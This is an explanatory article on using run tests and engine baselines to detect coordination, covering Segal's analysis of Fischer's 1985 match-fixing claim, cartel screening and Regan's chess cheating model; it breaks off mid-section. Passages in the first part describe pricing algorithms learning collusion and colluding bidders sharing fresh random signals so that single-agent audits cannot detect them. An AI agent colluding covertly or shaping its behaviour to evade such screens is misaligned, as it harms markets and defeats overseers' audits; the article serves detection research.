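# Using run tests and engine baselines to detect coordination between AI agents

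## What a run test measures and what it assumes

A run test compares the length of a run, or streak, of similar outcomes with the lengths that chance alone would produce. A run might be nine heads in a row or nine days on which two shops move their prices in the same direction. The comparison requires a probability for each outcome, which is one half for a fair coin but isn't known beforehand for a chess move, a price or a bid. One way to estimate it is to use an engine baseline, a program that models ordinary play, such as a chess engine or a simulated seller. The program faces the same situations, and its actions are used to estimate how often each outcome occurs without coordination. Segal's *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (2007) used run statistics and a chess program to examine the claim that two players had prearranged a world championship match.

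The same reasoning applies to AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. Agents now set prices, bid in auctions and post on websites, often alongside agents that belong to competitors. A run test requires only a record of what the agents did, so it suits an outsider who cannot read their messages or inspect their code. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in getting the probabilities that go into it right.

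### How long runs get by chance

Call the outcome of interest a success. Write p for its probability on each trial, q = 1 − p for the probability of a failure, and L for the length of the longest run of successes in n trials. Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, derives the typical size of L by counting. Toss a fair coin 250 times. Except at the very start, a run of heads can begin only right after a tail, and there are about 125 tails. A head follows about half of them, which makes some 63 runs of heads. About 32 of those reach a second head, 16 reach a third, and the halving continues until one run of seven or more is left. For general p there are about nq failures and about nq·p^k runs of at least k successes. Setting that count equal to one and solving for k gives the rule of thumb:

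L ≈ log(nq) / log(1/p)

Schilling tried the rule on ballots from one precinct in a contested Los Angeles election, where long strings of votes for one candidate raised the question of tampering. The candidate won 51.6% of the 252 votes, for which the rule gives a longest string of 7.3. The actual longest string was eight, which is no evidence of tampering.

Applied to longer sequences and other probabilities, the rule gives these values:

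| Success probability p | Typical longest run in 1,000 trials | In 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 76 | 121 |

Ten times as many trials adds only a fixed amount to the longest run, about 3 for the fair coin and 22 at p = 0.9. Raising p adds far more, because a run lasts until the first failure and failures become rarer. The formula divides by log(1/p), which, with natural logarithms, is close to the failure rate q when p is near one, so halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% nearly doubles the longest run. An analyst who puts p at 0.8 when it is 0.9 will mistake a typical longest run of 44 in 1,000 trials for a one-in-a-hundred event.

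*An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs* (Gordon, Schilling and Waterman, 1986) gives the theorem behind the rule. L behaves like the largest of about nq independent waiting times, rounded down to a whole number, and its spread around the typical value depends on p but hardly on n. For a fair coin, 95% of longest runs fall between about 2 below the prediction and 5 above it. A higher success probability makes the longest run both longer and harder to predict. For basketball free throws at a 90% success rate, Schilling predicts a record of 79 in a row, with a 95% range from 66 to 114.

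### From a long run to a verdict

A run is surprising only relative to a null model, the account of how the data would arise with no coordination. For the coin, the null model is a series of independent tosses with a one-half chance of heads. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The counting argument gives a good approximation to it:

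Pr(L ≥ k) ≈ 1 − exp(−nq·p^k)

The approximation gives a 39% chance of eight or more heads in a row somewhere in 250 tosses, close to Schilling's exact figure of 38%. It fails when p changes from trial to trial, as it does for prices and chess moves, and Markov chain embedding is used instead. This method tracks the length of the current run, which grows by one with that trial's success probability and otherwise returns to zero. It then adds up the probability that the run ever reaches length k.

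Raising an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, so about five in every hundred fair coins will set off the alarm. Looking for a pattern in many places, known as multiple testing, increases the risk of a false alarm. Twenty fair coins, each tested at the 5% level, give a 64% chance of at least one alarm. The best-known example of this effect is the roulette table in Monte Carlo where black came up 26 times in a row in August 1913. Schilling puts the chance that 26 spins chosen in advance all land on the same colour at 1 in 68,411,592. But across all the fair spins in history, which Schilling estimates at half a billion, the longest expected run is 27.

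Two outcomes are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For example, a second coin lands heads half the time whatever the first one did. Sellers' prices are rarely independent in this sense because the sellers face the same costs. The usable requirement is conditional independence, which means that two agents' actions are unrelated once the analyst holds fixed the information both agents can see.

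Ignoring a shared influence can make independent behaviour look coordinated. Suppose the wholesale price of petrol rises on half of all days, at random. Each of two stations raises its own price with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the others, and neither responds to the other's price. The stations match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 every day, so their longest matching run in a year is typically about three weeks. An analyst who ignores the wholesale price sees two stations that each raise prices half the time, so he expects them to match on half of all days, with a longest run of seven or eight days. He would give a three-week run a chance of about one in 11,000.

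*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured the dependence between two simulated predators' moves and labeled the result as isolating coordination through moves. The measure also rose when both predators reacted to the same situation without responding to each other, so the paper dropped that label.

### Agreement, learned collusion and parallel response

Coordination between programs has been studied longest in pricing. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) defines algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms in a competitive market learning to charge supracompetitive prices, meaning prices higher than competition would produce. The idea dates from around 2015. Since then, simulated sellers that learn by trial and error have reached such prices, and there is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports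 that in German petrol markets with just two local competitors, margins went up once both of them used pricing software, while adoption by a single competitor had no such effect.

People use "coordination" for at least three things here. The first is an explicit agreement carried out with software. In *United States v. Topkins*, an Amazon poster seller pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors by writing code that implemented their deal. The second is learned collusion, where each algorithm learns from experience, without any agreement, that high prices are profitable as long as the others keep theirs high. The third is parallel response, which is normal competitive behavior, such as two gas stations raising prices the morning after an oil shock.

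Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so explicit and tacit collusion have different legal consequences. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites the early finding that tacit collusion by autonomous algorithms does not breach the Sherman Act, the main American statute. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that highly collusive prices of the kind found in simulations require the designers to align their algorithms' parameters, which would make the collusion explicit. A run test on prices cannot settle this dispute, because any such alignment happens before the algorithms set their first prices.

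The patterns a run test can detect depend on which variables its null model holds fixed. Controlling for costs and demand removes parallel responses to them. Controlling for past prices as well may also remove learned collusion, because algorithms that have learned to punish a rival's price cut do so by reacting to past prices, and their next moves may well be unrelated once those prices are accounted for. But if the model leaves out past prices, a shop that matches a rival's discount from the day before will look suspicious even if it isn't colluding. No null model avoids both errors, so the analyst has to decide which kind of coordination the test should detect.

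### Run tests among cartel screens

Competition authorities already search market data for signs of cartels, which is called screening. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, by Harrington and Imhof, distinguishes structural screens, which look for markets where a cartel is likely to form (few firms, identical products, stable demand), from behavioural screens, which look for the conduct of an existing cartel. A run test is a behavioural screen. Harrington and Imhof divide behavioural screens by whether they look for collusive markers (patterns more consistent with collusion than with competition), abrupt changes in how prices arise, or anomalies that competition cannot explain.

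A long run of "no change" in prices can be a marker of collusion, because cartels tend to hold prices steady while costs move. In the frozen perch cartel, the coefficient of variation of prices (their standard deviation divided by their mean) was 0.022 during the cartel and 0.095 afterwards. With an engine baseline, the run test is instead an anomaly screen, because the engine models only uncoordinated play. A rejection then means that this model of competition does not fit, which could be due to collusion or to a poor model.

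The closest work to a run test in this field is a Gothenburg thesis, *Investigation of Bid Collusion within the Swedish Generic Drugs Market*, which tests whether the sequence of winning bidders for a drug is random. It used monthly bids on more than 1,900 drugs from 2010 to 2015 and flagged 231 products. The thesis looked for firms that bid the same price and win together, and for firms that take turns winning. Turn-taking makes runs of wins shorter than chance would produce, so a test that looks only for long runs would miss it. Neither long runs nor short ones prove collusion on their own. *Collusion in Public Procurement* points out that honest firms will take turns if a full order book raises their costs, and that one honest firm may keep winning because experience has lowered its costs.

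For these reasons, economists treat a suspicious screening result as grounds for further investigation. *Detecting Cartels* describes screening as triage, followed by a verification stage that must control for demand and cost. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) likewise treats parallel price movements as a possible sign of collusion only if costs and demand do not explain them, and adds that screens rarely provide sufficient proof of a breach. Screening can still help start a case, as in South Africa, where screening of the cement market justified a dawn raid. The raid prompted firms to apply for leniency, and convictions followed. A small p-value also does not give the probability that a cartel exists. Granlund and Rudholm present a method for estimating that probability in *Calculating the probability of collusion based on observed price patterns*.

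### Four choices in testing agents

Anyone who applies a run test to a log of agents' actions has to decide which outcome counts as a success, whose sequence to test, where to get the success probabilities, and how many sequences the search covered.

The definition of success determines p, and p determines how long a run to expect by chance. For example, if "both changed or both did not" counts as a success, two sellers that each leave their price alone on 95% of days will match about 90% of the time without any contact, and a five-week run of matches in a year is normal. Counting only days on which at least one price moved gives a shorter but more informative sequence. The analyst has to choose the definition before seeing the data, because trying several and keeping the most striking is itself multiple testing.

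A run test can be applied to a single agent's own record, such as its wins, or to the match sequence of two agents, which records whether they did the same kind of thing in each round. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that collusion can be undetectable from single-agent records. In its construction, colluding bidders share a fresh random signal in every round and shift their bids together, while each bidder's own history keeps exactly the statistical form it would have under competition. Any test that uses only one bidder's history therefore flags colluders at the same rate as honest bidders, however much data it has. In the paper's simulations, a test on pairs caught the collusion almost every time. The proof depends on the signal being new each round. When the signal persisted from round to round, each bidder's own sequence began to show it, so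 a single-agent run test may detect the collusion in that case.

The probabilities can come from a symmetry, as with the coin, but agents' actions seldom have one. Estimating them from frequencies in the data is easy but risky, because if the agents colluded throughout, the frequencies already reflect the collusion, p comes out too high, and the long runs look normal. A statistical model of market conditions is better. It predicts each action from costs, demand and whatever else the agents could see, and the residual is the part of the action it doesn't account for. If the model is right and the agents are independent given those conditions, their residuals should have the same sign about half the time, so matching signs can be treated like heads from a fair coin. An engine baseline goes further by simulating the uncoordinated agents themselves, but it requires trusting the simulation.

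The breadth of the search is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and if all of them are honest, a 5% false-positive rate will produce about 250 false alarms. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a match sequence of 1,000 fair-coin trials, this raises the run length needed for an alarm from 14 to 26.

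### What exists for AI agents

No published study appears to have applied the full chess procedure to the outputs of AI agents. That procedure combines a run statistic, a separate probability for each action and an engine as the baseline. Researchers have tested these parts separately, mostly on material other than agent outputs.

Several related tests exist. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, shuffled the names attached to agents' wiki edits to see whether different agents' edits clustered in time more than expected by chance. This permutation test does not measure runs. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, rewords one agent's message and checks whether its partner reacts to the change more than an uninvolved agent does. This exposes a hidden code but not collusion through shared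 incentives. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes a test that accumulates evidence step by step from the models' internal activity.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also fits Markov chains to agent logs, but to estimate reliability. Its results matter for computing run probabilities from such chains, because a chain can pass one check and still be the wrong model. In 15 simulated data sets, each step depended on the two before it. A check based on the time taken to reach an end state did not reveal that a chain using only the previous step was wrong, but comparing how well the one-step and two-step chains fitted the data revealed it in all 15.

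The most developed audit for pricing algorithms tests whether an individual seller could have earned more by systematically changing its prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found that this audit can miss supracompetitive prices when the regulator knows very little about the seller's costs. A run test whose null model leaves out costs has a similar weakness. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) bases the choice of test on what a regulator is allowed to see, from the full code and training data down to part of the price history. A run test can be done with the price history alone, but estimating its success probabilities usually requires more information.

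## The 1985 chess championship and a run of eighteen moves

Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov played five matches for the world chess championship between 1984 and 1990. The first had no limit on the number of games, and the title went to whoever reached six wins. Karpov led 5–0 after 27 games, and Kasparov won three of the next 21. After six months, the president of FIDE, the international chess federation, called the match off, citing the health of the players, and Karpov had lost ten kilograms by then. Kasparov won their 1985 match, which was limited to 24 games, and became the youngest champion up to then.

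Bobby Fischer, world champion from 1972 to 1975, insisted for years that Karpov and Kasparov had prearranged every game of the 1985 match, move by move. Many people put this down to Fischer's state of mind, but Segal thought the claim worth testing because it came from a former champion and because two others, Boris Spassky and the women's champion Zsuzsa Polgár, believed it too. It also rested on something countable, since the only concrete evidence Fischer published was that in game four White, starting on move 21, made "no less than 18 consecutive moves on the light squares".

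Karpov played White, and the game lasted 63 moves. For a run test, each White move is a trial, a move to a light square is a success, and the longest run L is 18. The next step is to find out how often an honest game would contain a run that long.

### From 5,540 moves to one game

Half of the 64 squares on a chessboard are light, so a success probability of one half looks natural. Segal first applied it to all 144 games of the five matches, strung together into a single sequence of 5,540 moves. By the rule of thumb for coin tosses, the typical longest run in such a sequence is about 11. Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, derived the approximation that Segal used for the chance of 18 or more:

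Pr(L < k) ≈ (1 − pθ) / ((k + 1 − kθ)·q) × 1/θ^(n+1)

Here θ is a number slightly above 1 that solves θ = 1 + q·p^k·θ^(k+1). To see where it comes from, consider the first failure. If n trials contain no run of k successes, a failure must come somewhere in the first k trials, and after it the count starts afresh with fewer trials left. Write F(n) for the chance of no such run in n trials. Then, as Holst and Konstantopoulos (2014), in *Runs in coin tossing*, show,

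F(n) = q·F(n−1) + q·p·F(n−2) + … + q·p^(k−1)·F(n−k)

A sequence that follows a rule like this soon shrinks by nearly the same factor at every step. If that factor is 1/θ, substituting F(n) = 1/θ^n into the rule gives the equation for θ. The fraction at the front of Feller's formula sets the level from which the sequence shrinks.

The approximation is good even for very short sequences. Of the 32 possible sequences of five fair coin tosses, 13 contain no two heads in a row, a probability of 0.4063. With k = 2, θ is 1.236 and the formula gives 0.4058.

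Anyone who wants to repeat Segal's calculation should take the formula from Feller, because both the electronic reprint of Segal's paper and Segal's 2006 working paper omit the q in the denominator. Including the q gives Segal's reported chance of 0.0105 for a run of 18 among the 5,540 moves, while omitting it gives 0.505, so the error must be in the printed formula and not in the calculation. Holst and Konstantopoulos reach a formula that looks different but reduces to Feller's, including the q. The reprint also gives 0.0105 as the chance of a run longer than 18, but the working paper correctly gives it as the chance of a run of 18 or more.

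A chance of one in a hundred is unusual but hardly incredible, and it overstates how surprising the run was. Segal points out that Fischer would presumably have been just as struck by 18 dark squares in a row. A run by Black would also have supported his claim equally well. Counting runs on either colour of square by either player raises the chance to about 4%.

Stringing the games together is also odd because it counts runs that begin in one game and end in the next, which nobody would notice. Segal therefore turned to game four by itself, where the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. A run of at least 18 in 63 moves can begin on move 1, with probability p^18. It can also begin on any of the 45 moves from 2 to 46, each with probability q·p^18 because a dark-square move must come just before the run. With p = 0.5 the total is 23.5/2^18, or 0.0000896, about 1 in 11,000.

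But Fischer picked game four after he could look through every game for something strange. Segal allowed for this with a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the p-value by 144, the number of games, to get 0.013. The choice of 144 is debatable because Fischer's accusation concerned the 24 games of 1985, and multiplying by 24 gives 0.002. Segal also notes that the correction ignores game length, although a long game has far more chances for a run of 18 than a short one.

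Either way, an analyst using a 5% threshold would have flagged the run. Segal calls 0.013 not overly incredible, but that is a subjective judgment. A better objection to all these figures is that they treat a chess move as a coin toss.

### A probability for every move

The share of White's possible moves that go to light squares depends on which pieces are left and where they stand. Before the first move, it is half. After pawn to e4, Fischer's favourite opening move, it is at least two-thirds. Bishops matter most, because a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. Game four had opposite-coloured bishops, meaning each player had one bishop and the two moved on different colours. A player whose only bishop moves on light squares will make many light-square moves even without a plot.

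Segal considered modelling each move from features such as the bishops, the knights and the pawn structure, much as a study of baseball had modelled hitting streaks from features such as whether the team was playing at home. He decided that these features would be too hard to choose and measure. Instead he set the success probability at move i to the share of White's legal moves that end on a light square:

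p_i = (legal moves to a light square) / (all legal moves)

At move 21, where the run begins, White had 43 legal moves and 33 of them led to light squares, so p was 0.77. If that share had held for the whole game, the chance of a run of 18 or more would have been 0.096, about a thousand times the fair-coin figure. (The hand calculation gives 0.098, because it counts games with two such runs twice. Taking out the overlap leaves 0.096.)

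The same calculation gives these results for other constant values:

| Chance that a move goes to a light square | Chance of a run of 18 or more in 63 moves |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00009 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 |

The value at move 21 is an extreme one for this game, so 0.096 is too high, just as 0.0000896 is too low. To let the probability change from move to move, Segal used Markov chain embedding, which Fu and Koutras published in 1994. For runs of two, the chain has three states, one for each length of the current run, and trial i moves it between them with these probabilities:

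| From | To no current run | To a run of one | To a run of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current run | q_i | p_i | 0 |
| A run of one | q_i | 0 | p_i |
| A run of two | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row keeps the chain where it is, because a later failure cannot undo a run that has already happened.

Take three trials with success probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The chain starts with no current run. After the first trial it is equally likely to have no run or a run of one. On the second trial both of these return to "no current run" with probability 0.2, and otherwise each moves one state to the right. The third trial works the same way with 0.4 and 0.6:

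| After trial | No current run | Run of one | Run of two reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (p = 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 (p = 0.6) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The chance of a run of at least two successes is 0.64. A direct count gives the same result. The first two trials succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the first fails and the next two succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24.

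The order of the probabilities matters. If the 0.8 comes first and the 0.5 second, the chance of a run of two falls to 0.46, because the middle trial is part of every possible run of two and is now the least likely to succeed. Replacing all three values with their average, 0.63, gives 0.55. An analyst who knows only the average success rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of a run.

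For a run of 18 the chain has 19 states, and the matrix keeps the same shape. Every row except the last has q_i in the first column and p_i one place to the right of the diagonal, and the last row has a single 1 at its end. Call the matrix for move i Λ_i. Then

Pr(L < k) = π₀ · Λ₁ · Λ₂ · … · Λₙ · U

where π₀ is the row (1, 0, …, 0), which starts the chain with no current run, and U is a column of ones with a zero at the bottom, which adds up every state except the last. Segal multiplied the 63 matrices for game four and found a 0.0065 chance of a run of 18 or more. That is about 70 times the fair-coin figure, and a constant success probability of just under 0.65 would give the same result.

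This was Segal's final p-value for the run, and he did not find it incredible. He compared it with Joe DiMaggio's 56-game hitting streak in baseball, for which Short and Wasserman had calculated a probability of 0.0000486, which they did not find overwhelming. The comparison doesn't help much because, as Segal notes, the baseball figure changes dramatically depending on whether the calculation covers a season, a career or the whole history of the sport.

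The number of games is a better reason not to find the p-value of 0.0065 suspicious. Segal did not correct for it because he already thought the p-value unremarkable, but 0.0065 would still trigger an alarm set at 5%. If all the games were honest and independent, the chance that at least one of the 24 games in 1985 would give a p-value this low is at most about 14%. For all 144 games, it is at most about 61%.

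The legal-move share is also a crude estimate of what a strong player is likely to do. It gives a move that throws away the queen the same weight as the best move on the board. If only three of White's 43 legal moves were worth considering and all three went to light squares, the true success probability would be close to one, not 0.77. If the good moves went to dark squares instead, 0.77 would be too high. Segal's matrices would work just as well with move probabilities from a modern engine model, which can estimate what a strong player would choose. The same problem arises with prices, since a seller could set almost any price but would seriously consider only a few.

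Even with a separate probability for each move, the calculation assumes that, given the position, White's success on one move does not affect the chance of success on the next. This is doubtful because players make plans that last several moves. Embedding can handle simple dependence because the state of the chain already shows whether the last trial succeeded. Suppose a trial succeeds with probability 0.5 at the start or after a failure, and 0.8 after a success. The chance of a run of two in three trials is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, compared with 0.375 for a fair coin.

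In 1996, Lou extended the method of Fu and Koutras to test for dependence between trials whose success probabilities may vary. Segal decided against using the extension on game four because nobody knows how much one chess move should depend on the colour of the last, and Lou's own results suggested that 63 moves would be too few to detect the dependence. Segal also tried a Bayesian method for finding points where the success probability changes, but found nothing notable in the game.

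Another way around the problem is to take the total number of successes as given. Lou (1997), in *An application of the method of finite Markov chain imbedding to runs*, used embedding to find the exact distribution of success runs under that condition. This distribution does not depend on p. If two of three independent trials succeed, for example, the three possible arrangements are equally likely whatever the value of p, and two of them contain a run of two. This works only if p is the same on every trial, and the legal-move shares show that it isn't in chess. Segal also objected to conditional tests here because the total number of light-square moves is of no interest in itself.

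Embedding works for statistics other than the longest run. Antzoulakos, Bersimis and Koutras adapted it in *On the Distribution of the Total Number of Run Lengths* to the combined length of all runs of at least k successes. That statistic would register several fairly long runs as well as a single very long one, so it would suit an analyst who expects agents to coordinate on and off.

### Scoring the moves with Fritz

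A run of light-square moves means little if the best moves happened to be on light squares. Karpov was the reigning champion, and nobody would suspect a champion who made 18 good moves in a row. Segal therefore compared the quality of the moves inside and outside the run. He used Fritz, a chess program that had drawn an eight-game match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and a four-game match with Kasparov in 2003. Fritz had to identify strong moves consistently, with no bias for or against the moves in the run, but it didn't have to be a better judge than Karpov.

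For each of White's 63 moves, Segal took Fritz's score for the move played and subtracted its score for the best move available, because raw scores vary with the stage of the game. Zero means that Karpov played Fritz's first choice, and a more negative number means a worse move. Segal then used a t-test to compare the 18 moves in the run with the 45 outside it. The moves in the run were somewhat better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.27). He got the same result when he compared the run only with the nine moves before it and the nine after it, when he divided each difference by the best score, and when he replaced the scores with ranks.

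It's no surprise when a champion finds an obvious best move. Segal therefore also fitted logistic regressions for whether Karpov's move was Fritz's first choice, adjusting for the number of legal moves and for how closely Fritz scored the leading candidates. Several versions, with different measures of closeness, showed no sign that Karpov's moves in the run matched Fritz more or less often than his other moves.

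Segal acknowledges that these comparisons may have too little statistical power, and a rough calculation supports this. A t-test comparing 18 moves with 45 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.8 standard deviations. If Karpov matched Fritz's first choice half the time outside the run, he would have had to match it about 86% of the time inside the run for the same chance of detection.

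More data wouldn't solve everything, because it isn't clear how a prearranged game should score on this measure. Moves worked out at home might be better than moves found at the board, a player who had agreed to lose might play worse ones, and a careful script would consist of ordinary grandmaster moves. The test also compares one part of the game with another, but Fischer claimed that the players had arranged all of it. If so, the 45 moves outside the run were prearranged too and can't serve as a baseline for the 18 inside it.

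Fritz was also not used to calculate the run probabilities, which came from the legal moves alone, so it was not an engine baseline for the run test.

### Eleven comparable games and one of Fischer's

Comparing the run in game four with runs in large collections of chess games requires no model of the moves. If other strong players produce runs of 18 in similar positions, the run needs no special explanation, whatever the right value of p. Segal ran three searches.

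He first searched an online collection of more than two million games for the exact position before White's 21st move and found it in no other game. He then searched a commercial database of 1,327,059 games for similar endings. He counted games that lasted at least 80 moves, had players with an average rating of at least 2500 (grandmaster level), and at some stage had opposite-coloured bishops, three or four pawns, and no knights, rooks or queens. Eleven games qualified, and their longest runs were 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 17, 18, 20, 21, 29 and 46 moves. Five of these were at least as long as Karpov's.

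This is useful evidence, but the games do not closely match game four. At 63 moves, game four would have failed the length requirement, though this difference is minor because the longest run grows only slowly with the length of a sequence. The pieces matter more, because a knight lands on the opposite colour every time it moves. Endings without knights therefore favour long runs on one colour, and Karpov began his run with a knight capture. A closer comparison would use many more than eleven middlegames with similar pieces on the board.

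In a 1988 game between Jan Timman and Valery Salov, Black made the 46-move run and White made a separate run of 34. Segal gives the 46-move run a p-value of 2.24 × 10⁻¹³, about one in four trillion. This is close to what a fair coin would give for a game of 81 moves, so the comparable figure for game four is the fair-coin 0.0000896, not the 0.0065 from legal moves. When a null model makes an actual game this improbable, it is more likely that the model is wrong than that the game was prearranged. If 95% of Black's moves in that game would normally have gone to the same colour, the chance of a run of 46 would be about 26%.

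Segal's last search covered Fischer's own games. Of the 827 in the database, five had opposite-coloured bishops and lasted at least 50 moves. In one of these, a 57-move game against Samuel Reshevsky at the 1957 United States Championship, Fischer made 13 consecutive moves to dark squares, starting on move 34. The probability of such a run, calculated from the legal moves, was 0.0023, compared with 0.0065 for game four, so by Fischer's own standard of evidence his game was more suspicious than Karpov's.

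This works well as a reply to Fischer, but 0.0023 has a multiple-testing problem of its own. Segal found the run by looking through five games, and in each game either player could have had a long run on either colour. That makes 20 sequences, and multiplying by 20 raises the p-value to about 0.05. The run may also be a sign that legal-move shares understate how strongly players in these positions favour one colour. If so, 0.0065 is also too small, and the run in game four is less surprising than Segal's final figure implies.

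### Whether a fixed game would contain the run

A rare event is evidence of a fix only if it happens more often in fixed games than in honest ones. Suppose that a run of 18 turns up in 0.65% of honest games like game four and in 0.65% of prearranged games. Seeing the run should then not change anyone's mind about whether the game was fixed. Fischer's argument needs a reason why two players preparing a game would keep sending White's pieces to light squares, and it is hard to think of one. The run also comes from White's moves alone, although arranging a game takes two players.

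The same reasoning limits what Segal's null result can show. If fixed games don't contain unusual runs of colour, an ordinary run isn't evidence that a game was honest. Two grandmasters who had memorised a plausible game would pass the run test, the comparison with Fritz and the database search. Segal also tested only one game, while Fischer's accusation covered all 24 in the match. His study removes the one piece of evidence Fischer offered, but it leaves open whether the players had arranged the games.

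Run tests are better suited to sellers in this respect, because cartels tend to hold prices steady, so the analyst has reason to expect long runs before looking at the data. Fischer noticed a pattern first and then took it as proof of a plot he already believed in.

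## Chess cheating screens and the engine as a baseline

Segal needed the probability that a strong player would choose each move, but settled for counting legal moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master at chess, estimates these probabilities to catch players who get their moves from a computer. Regan recounts in *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026) that he took up the problem after Kramnik was accused of using the chess program Fritz in the 2006 world championship match. FIDE now uses his system.

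Stockfish, a leading engine, is rated some 700 points above the best human player, so its choices show what a player should do rather than what the player will probably do. Regan's model provides a baseline for human play by estimating how often a player of a given strength would choose each of the moves the engine has evaluated.

### From move values to move probabilities

An engine values each legal move in pawns, so a move valued 0.40 below the best one is two-fifths of a pawn worse. The model uses only these values and the player's strength, not the pieces or squares. Its main principle is that the better the best move is than the alternatives, the more often a person will find it. If five moves are about equally good and the rest are much worse, each of the five should have about a 20% chance of being played.

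Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, put this into a formula. Call the best move 1, and write δ_i for the gap in value between it and move i. They first scale the gap, because players who are well ahead care less about small losses. Giving away one pawn's worth of value counts as 0.69 in a level position but only 0.29 for a player who was three pawns up. The probabilities then follow from two equations:

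y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)

p_i = p_1^(1/y_i), where all the p_i add up to 1

The best move has y = 1, and y falls towards zero as moves get worse. A smaller y raises p_1 to a higher power, so worse moves get smaller probabilities. The two skill parameters are s, for sensitivity, and c, for consistency. A player with a low s notices small differences in value, and a player with a high c seldom makes large mistakes. Regan and Haworth fitted both to thousands of positions at each level of the Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. They found s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for elite grandmasters rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for club players rated 1600.

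Take a position with only three legal moves, whose scaled gaps are 0, 0.10 and 0.40. For the 2700 player, (0.10/0.080)^0.513 is 1.12, so 1/y for the second move is e^1.12, or 3.07. The same steps give 9.81 for the third move. The best move's probability must therefore satisfy p + p^3.07 + p^9.81 = 1, and trial and error gives p = 0.68. Repeating this for the 1600 player gives the last column:

| Move | Scaled gap | Rated 2700 | Rated 1600 |
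|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 68% | 59% |
| Second | 0.10 | 30% | 31% |
| Third | 0.40 | 2% | 10% |

The two players choose the slightly inferior move about equally often. The grandmaster's advantage is in avoiding the bad one.

Economists usually model choices with a simpler formula, in which the gap in value between two options determines the ratio of their probabilities. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) reports that this formula badly underestimates how often players choose the second- and third-best moves. The formula with powers comes much closer. For players rated 2700, it predicted that 56.2% of moves would match the engine's first choice, and the actual figure was 56.3%. The fit was looser for players rated 1900, with 46.5% predicted and 45.0% observed.

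A baseline needs a probability for every move because many positions have no obvious best move. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) looked at 6,082 positions with at least ten moves within a quarter of a pawn of the best. Players chose the engine's top move 18% of the time, and 24% of their moves were outside its top ten.

### A quick screen and a full test

The full model needs hours of computing for each game, so Regan first runs a quick screen on every player in a tournament. The screen counts how often the player's moves match the engine's first choice and measures how much value they give away, then compares both with the averages for the player's rating. *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) gives a match rate of about 39 moves in 100 for a player rated 1400 and about 61 for one rated 2800. The resulting score, called the Raw Outlier Index, has a mean of 50 and a standard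 deviation of 5, the same as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin.

Screening scores up to 60 are normal. An honest player has about a 1-in-750 chance of reaching 65 and a 1-in-30,000 chance of reaching 70. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so honest players should produce about 130 scores of 65 or more each year, including about three of 70 or more. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s received a 75 on the screen after scoring only four points out of nine. If the index followed the bell curve exactly, honest play would produce a 75 about once in 35 years, so extreme scores are probably more common than the curve implies.

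One likely reason is that the screen ignores how hard the positions were. The full test takes this into account. For each position the player faced, the model gives the probability of the engine's first choice, and adding these up gives the expected number of matches. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds the expected one:

z = (matches − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

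Suppose a player rated about 2100 matches the engine on 121 of 200 moves. The average for that rating is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the player is three standard deviations above average and scores 65 on the screen. Now suppose half the positions had a clear best move, which the model gives such a player an 80% chance of finding, and the other half were hard, with a 30% chance. The expected number of matches rises to 110, the standard deviation is 6.1, and z falls to 1.8. Regan says a full test most often finds that the positions were more clear-cut than usual, and that the player's score often returns to normal. Similarly, a seller whose costs have just jumped has only one sensible response.

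Regan runs the same kind of test on the value lost and on how often the player chose any of several equally good moves. The skill parameters come from the player's rating, not from the games under suspicion. If they came from those games, a cheater's engine moves would make the cheater look stronger, and the matches with the engine would no longer be surprising.

### What a high score means when cheating is rare

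Regan estimates that about 1 in 10,000 players cheats over the board and about 1 in 50 cheats online. Suppose a test catches every cheater but also flags 1 in 1,000 honest players. Among 10,000 over-the-board players, it would flag one cheater and about ten honest players, so a flagged player would have only a 1-in-11 chance of being guilty. Among 10,000 online players, it would flag 200 cheaters and about ten honest players, so the chance of guilt would be 95%.

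The same calculation for various z-scores gives the chance that a flagged player cheated, again assuming that the test catches every cheater:

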